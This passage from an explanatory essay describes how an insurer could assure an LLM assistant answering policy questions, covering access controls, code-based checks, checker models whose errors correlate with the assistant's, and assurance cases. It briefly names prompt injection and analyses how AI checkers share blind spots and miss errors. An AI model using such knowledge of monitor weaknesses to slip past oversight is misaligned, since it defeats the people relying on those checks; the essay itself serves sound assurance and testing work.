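| Data handling | The system deletes transcripts after the agreed period | Insert old records, run the deletion and see what remains |
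| Logging | Every answer has a complete record | Send 1,000 questions and count the complete records |
| Output format | The decision field contains "covered", "not covered" or "ask staff" | Supply a malformed response and confirm that the website withholds it |
| Fallback | The website shows a phone number if the model fails | Disconnect the supplier, then simulate an error and a blank reply |

Conventional methods work best when the control is outside the model. If the search software opens only the logged-in customer's documents, the model never receives anyone else's, so no wording of a question can make it reveal them. If the insurer relied instead on an instruction such as "never discuss another customer's policy", it would have to test that instruction against many wordings of a question, and again after every model change.

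Some conventional checks need to be extended. *Security Assurance in the Age of Generative AI* (Grzelak, Olive and Pande, 2025) describes how Google expanded its existing security work to scan for more types of vulnerabilities. The insurer would also have to test for prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the model in a question or document.

These checks also do not show that an answer is right. "Covered" is a valid entry in the decision field even when the policy excludes the loss, and the day count will be wrong if the dates are wrong.

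### Giving the model less to do

In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) distinguish "safe AI" from "safe use of AI". Safe AI means trying to make the model itself trustworthy, for example through further training or better prompts. Safe use means treating the model as an untrusted component and checking its output from outside. Bloomfield and Rushby favour safe use because nobody knows exactly how these models work, and further training cannot remove the huge number of individually rare defects.

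Bloomfield and Rushby place systems on a scale according to how much of the work AI does. A self-driving car is near one end because a great deal of conventional engineering surrounds its AI. Systems that are little more than a wrapper around a general-purpose language model are near the other end, and the insurer's first version fits this description. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that nobody can depend on or assure such a system unless something outside the model checks its output.

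That seems too strong for a 1% requirement, which the insurer could support by testing alone. Bloomfield and Rushby's background is in critical systems such as aircraft flight control, and *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024) applies lessons from those systems to AI. Their argument gets stronger as the acceptable error rate falls, because testing soon requires more answers than anyone can grade.

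The insurer can move along the scale by narrowing the model's task. In the burst pipe case, the website could ask when the policyholder left and returned, and ordinary code could count the 35 days and compare them with the 30-day limit. The model would only have to recognise that the question concerns an empty home and explain the result. Suppose again that 2% of questions are about empty homes, and that the assistant gets 10% of those wrong and 0.5% of the rest. Empty homes then account for 20 errors a week and all other subjects for 49, so one rule in code could remove up to 29% of the errors. Someone has to write and maintain each rule, so this makes sense mainly for clauses that cause frequent or expensive mistakes.

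Code can also check sources. The insurer can require the model to quote the deciding clause word for word, then have a program look for that exact text in the current policy. This would catch an invented law or an altered limit, but not an answer based only on the paragraph about burst pipes, because that quotation is genuine. To catch such omissions, the insurer needs a list of the exclusions that apply to each type of cover. The program can then withhold any promise to pay for a burst pipe unless the model also received the paragraph on empty homes. The model might still misapply that paragraph, but a policyholder who sees the 30-day limit quoted could notice the mistake.

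The assistant should refuse questions outside its scope, such as those about legal disputes, and give a phone number instead. A model usually has to recognise these questions, so the insurer has to test refusals as it tests other answers. Answers that fail a check should go to a person, along with the question and the retrieved passages. If the checks withhold 300 answers a week and each takes ten minutes to handle, the claims team needs another 50 hours a week. At night, the assistant should tell the policyholder when someone will call back, instead of sending the doubtful answer.

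### How many errors a checker leaves

Suppose the assistant misstates what a policy covers in 100 of its 10,000 answers a week, and the insurer adds a second model that catches 80% of those errors. If staff correct every error it flags, 20 a week still reach policyholders, or 0.2% of answers. If staff correct only nine in ten of the flagged errors, 28 reach policyholders. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) distinguishes the chance of flagging an error from the chance of repairing it, and treats errors in the checkers' blind spot separately.

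The figure of 20 is reliable only if the insurer measured the 80% on this assistant's own errors. A rate measured on another model's mistakes, or on errors that staff planted, may be much too high, because two models can have the same blind spots. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false statement:

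$$P(\text{both wrong}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

$p_1$ is the share of false statements that the assistant accepts, $p_2$ is the share that the checker accepts, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated. For a simple yes-or-no question about cover, $p_1$ is the assistant's 1% error rate. If the checker accepts 20% of false statements in general, $p_2$ is 20%.

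| Correlation between errors | Errors missed out of 100 | Catch rate on the assistant's errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 80% |
| 0.05 | 40 | 60% |
| 0.10 | 60 | 40% |
| 0.20 | Almost 100 | Almost 0% |

A correlation as small as 0.05 doubles the number of errors that get through. At 0.20, nearly all the assistant's errors are among the 20% of false statements that the checker accepts.

Gorbett and colleagues measured these correlations for 15 open-weight models on five datasets. Their values do not fit the table because the models accepted false statements far more often than 1% of the time, and the highest possible correlation depends on the error rates. Their comparison of model families is more useful. When they read the models' verdicts from internal signals, pairing models from different families instead of the same one lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share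 of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second way of reading the signals, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Buying the checker from a different company may therefore help very little.

More accurate checkers are not necessarily more independent either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors were more strongly correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of grading model, though the reason is not clear from its data.

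Adding more checkers has a similar limit. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first supported the second, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, so by the same formula that discounts repeated runs of one question, the panel was worth

$$\frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} = 2.18$$

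independent votes. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. The right answer was the majority view of 100 people, and Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed, so some of these errors are debatable. The models are also old by now. But the task is close to checking whether a policy clause supports an answer.

The checker's catch rate can also change when the assistant's model changes. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models as both writers and checkers, and found that checkers caught a smaller share of the errors made by stronger writers. *Hard2Verify* (2025) found the same pattern when GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 checked one another's mathematics. If the insurer switches to a model that makes only 50 errors a week, but the checker's catch rate drops from 80% to 60%, policyholders still receive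 20 wrong answers a week.

To measure the catch rate properly, the insurer needs real errors that people found without the checker's help. Randomly sampling 300 answers a week, before the checker sees them, would give about three errors a week, or about 78 in half a year. If the checker catches 62 of those 78, its true catch rate is plausibly anywhere from 69% to 87%.

Gorbett and colleagues also describe a partial check that needs no reference answers. The insurer asks both models, separately, whether "the policy covers this loss" and "the policy does not cover this loss" are true. If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. The check misses cases where both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, because that looks the same as agreement on the right answer.

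The insurer can test the assistant and the checker together, so it does not have to wait half a year to release the assistant. Any blind spot they share then shows up as wrong answers in the test. The extra checks also make the 1% claim easier to prove. The assistant has a 13% chance of passing the 773-question test that allows three wrong answers if its true error rate is 0.8%, and a 93% chance if the rate is 0.2%.

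### Putting the assurance case together

The insurer can now set out its argument for release. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) limits its top-level claim to a system "operating within its defined scope". The insurer's equivalent might be that when home insurance policyholders ask about their cover in English through the website, at most 1% of the answers they receive misstate it. Several narrower claims support it or limit the harm if it turns out to be false:

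| Claim | Evidence | Stated gap |
|---|---|---|
| Customers can reach only their own documents | Code review and access tests | How the supplier stores the questions it receives |
| At most 1% of answers misstated the cover at release | 773 fresh questions with no more than three wrong answers | Errors the graders missed, and later changes in what people ask |
| At most 3% of questions fail in any of five wordings | The wording test | Phrasings outside the test |
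| Policyholders use the configuration the insurer tested | The configuration record and daily checks for changes | The supplier's weights, filters and hardware |
| The insurer will notice and respond if answers get worse | Graded samples, a tested off switch and someone on call | About eight days to detect a doubling of the error rate from 1% to 2% |
| A new model will not go live untested | The re-testing plan and weekly reading of supplier notices | Changes the supplier does not announce |

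The argument is the reason the evidence is enough. For the second claim, the reason is that an assistant with an error rate of 1% or more would pass at most 5% of the time, provided the questions are a random sample of real ones and the underwriters grade them correctly. The insurer then has to support each of those conditions or list it as a gap.

The supplier's part is the hardest to complete. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) proposes modular assurance cases, in which a manufacturer builds on its suppliers' cases. An insurer that rents a model may have no such case to build on. Bloomfield and Rushby want developers to provide interfaces that let the organisations bearing the risk obtain assurance evidence. Until developers do, the insurer has to rely mainly on its own tests.

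A gap need not prevent release, but someone with the authority to stop the project should accept it in writing and state what would change their mind. The insurer could also start with one in ten policyholders. At a 1% error rate, about ten people a week would get a wrong answer instead of 100, and a weekly sample of 300 answers would be about as informative as it would be with a full release.

One objection to safety cases is that a well-written one can make people more confident than they should be. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a recent safety case, but the official inquiry found that the people responsible for it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had left many hazards unresolved.

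In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) respond to weaknesses in traditional assurance by asking for more rigour. They want each step of the argument to be deductive, meaning that its conclusion must be true if the statements supporting it are true. "The assistant passed its test, so it is accurate enough" does not meet that standard. To make it deductive, the insurer would have to add that the questions were representative, the graders were reliable and the result was not luck. A reader can then ask for evidence of each statement. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that this can require more evidence.

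Deductive steps do not help if everyone involved believes a false statement, as the Nimrod team apparently did. The insurer should therefore also ask someone who did not write the case to try to disprove it. For example, a claims handler could spend a week looking for questions that pass every automatic check and still get a wrong answer.

### Whether AI needs a new kind of assurance

The insurer's case combines old methods with newer ones, and specialists disagree about how new the problem is. Badagi and colleagues describe AI systems as "a different kind of infrastructure" that needs a new assurance model. They argue that passing tests is evidence that ordinary software is correct, while testing an AI system can only reduce and limit the risk of failure.

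The access controls do not fit that description. They are part of an AI system, but traditional tests work on them as well as ever, and Badagi and colleagues' own scheme depends on such tests. The contrast also makes ordinary testing sound more conclusive than it is, since testers can try only a small fraction of the premium calculator's possible inputs too. Badagi and colleagues have a much stronger case when a system prompt is edited, because nobody can tell which answers the edit will change.

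Lee and colleagues take the more moderate view that AI changes where and when uncertainty arises. Their examples include abilities that developers discover only after training, the lack of stable right answers to test against, model changes outside the owner's control, and behaviour that depends heavily on prompts, documents and tools. They also point to the growing use of numerical thresholds to decide what is acceptable.

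An insurer that hosts an open-weight model itself can undo part of this shift by freezing the weights and serving software, so that ordinary configuration control works again. Customers of a hosted model cannot do this, as Google showed when it rerouted requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some items on Lee and colleagues' list are less specific to AI, however. Aviation has long used numerical safety targets, and any online service can change without its customers' permission.

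Others see more use for existing methods. In *Controls For Retrieval-Augmented Generation In GxP* (Pharmaceutical Online, September 2026), the consultant Ulrich Köllisch points out that drug manufacturers already use statistics to validate variable processes such as visual inspection. Inspectors looking for particles in vials will miss some, so a factory can give them vials with known defects and measure how many they find. Köllisch says the principles of GAMP 5, an industry guide to validating computer systems, apply fully to AI, although monitoring and change control become more important.

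The insurer's 773-question test works for the same reason as the vial test, but the comparison is weaker for errors that nobody thought to include. A factory usually knows what defects to put in its test vials, whereas the assistant may invent a law or mishandle an unfamiliar phrase. Similarly, the rules for opaque components in medical devices work well for a software library with a published list of faults, but less well for a model without one.

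Measuring an error rate by sampling is therefore an old method that still works. AI systems differ in kind from traditional software in what testers can infer about inputs they have not tried. A test of the premium calculator at age 40 is good evidence about age 41, but engineers have no comparable way to show that a model that correctly answers one question about an empty home will correctly answer the next. The insurer can accept that because its requirement concerns an average over thousands of answers. But a policyholder about to leave home for five weeks depends on a single answer, so the insurer has its staff confirm it.
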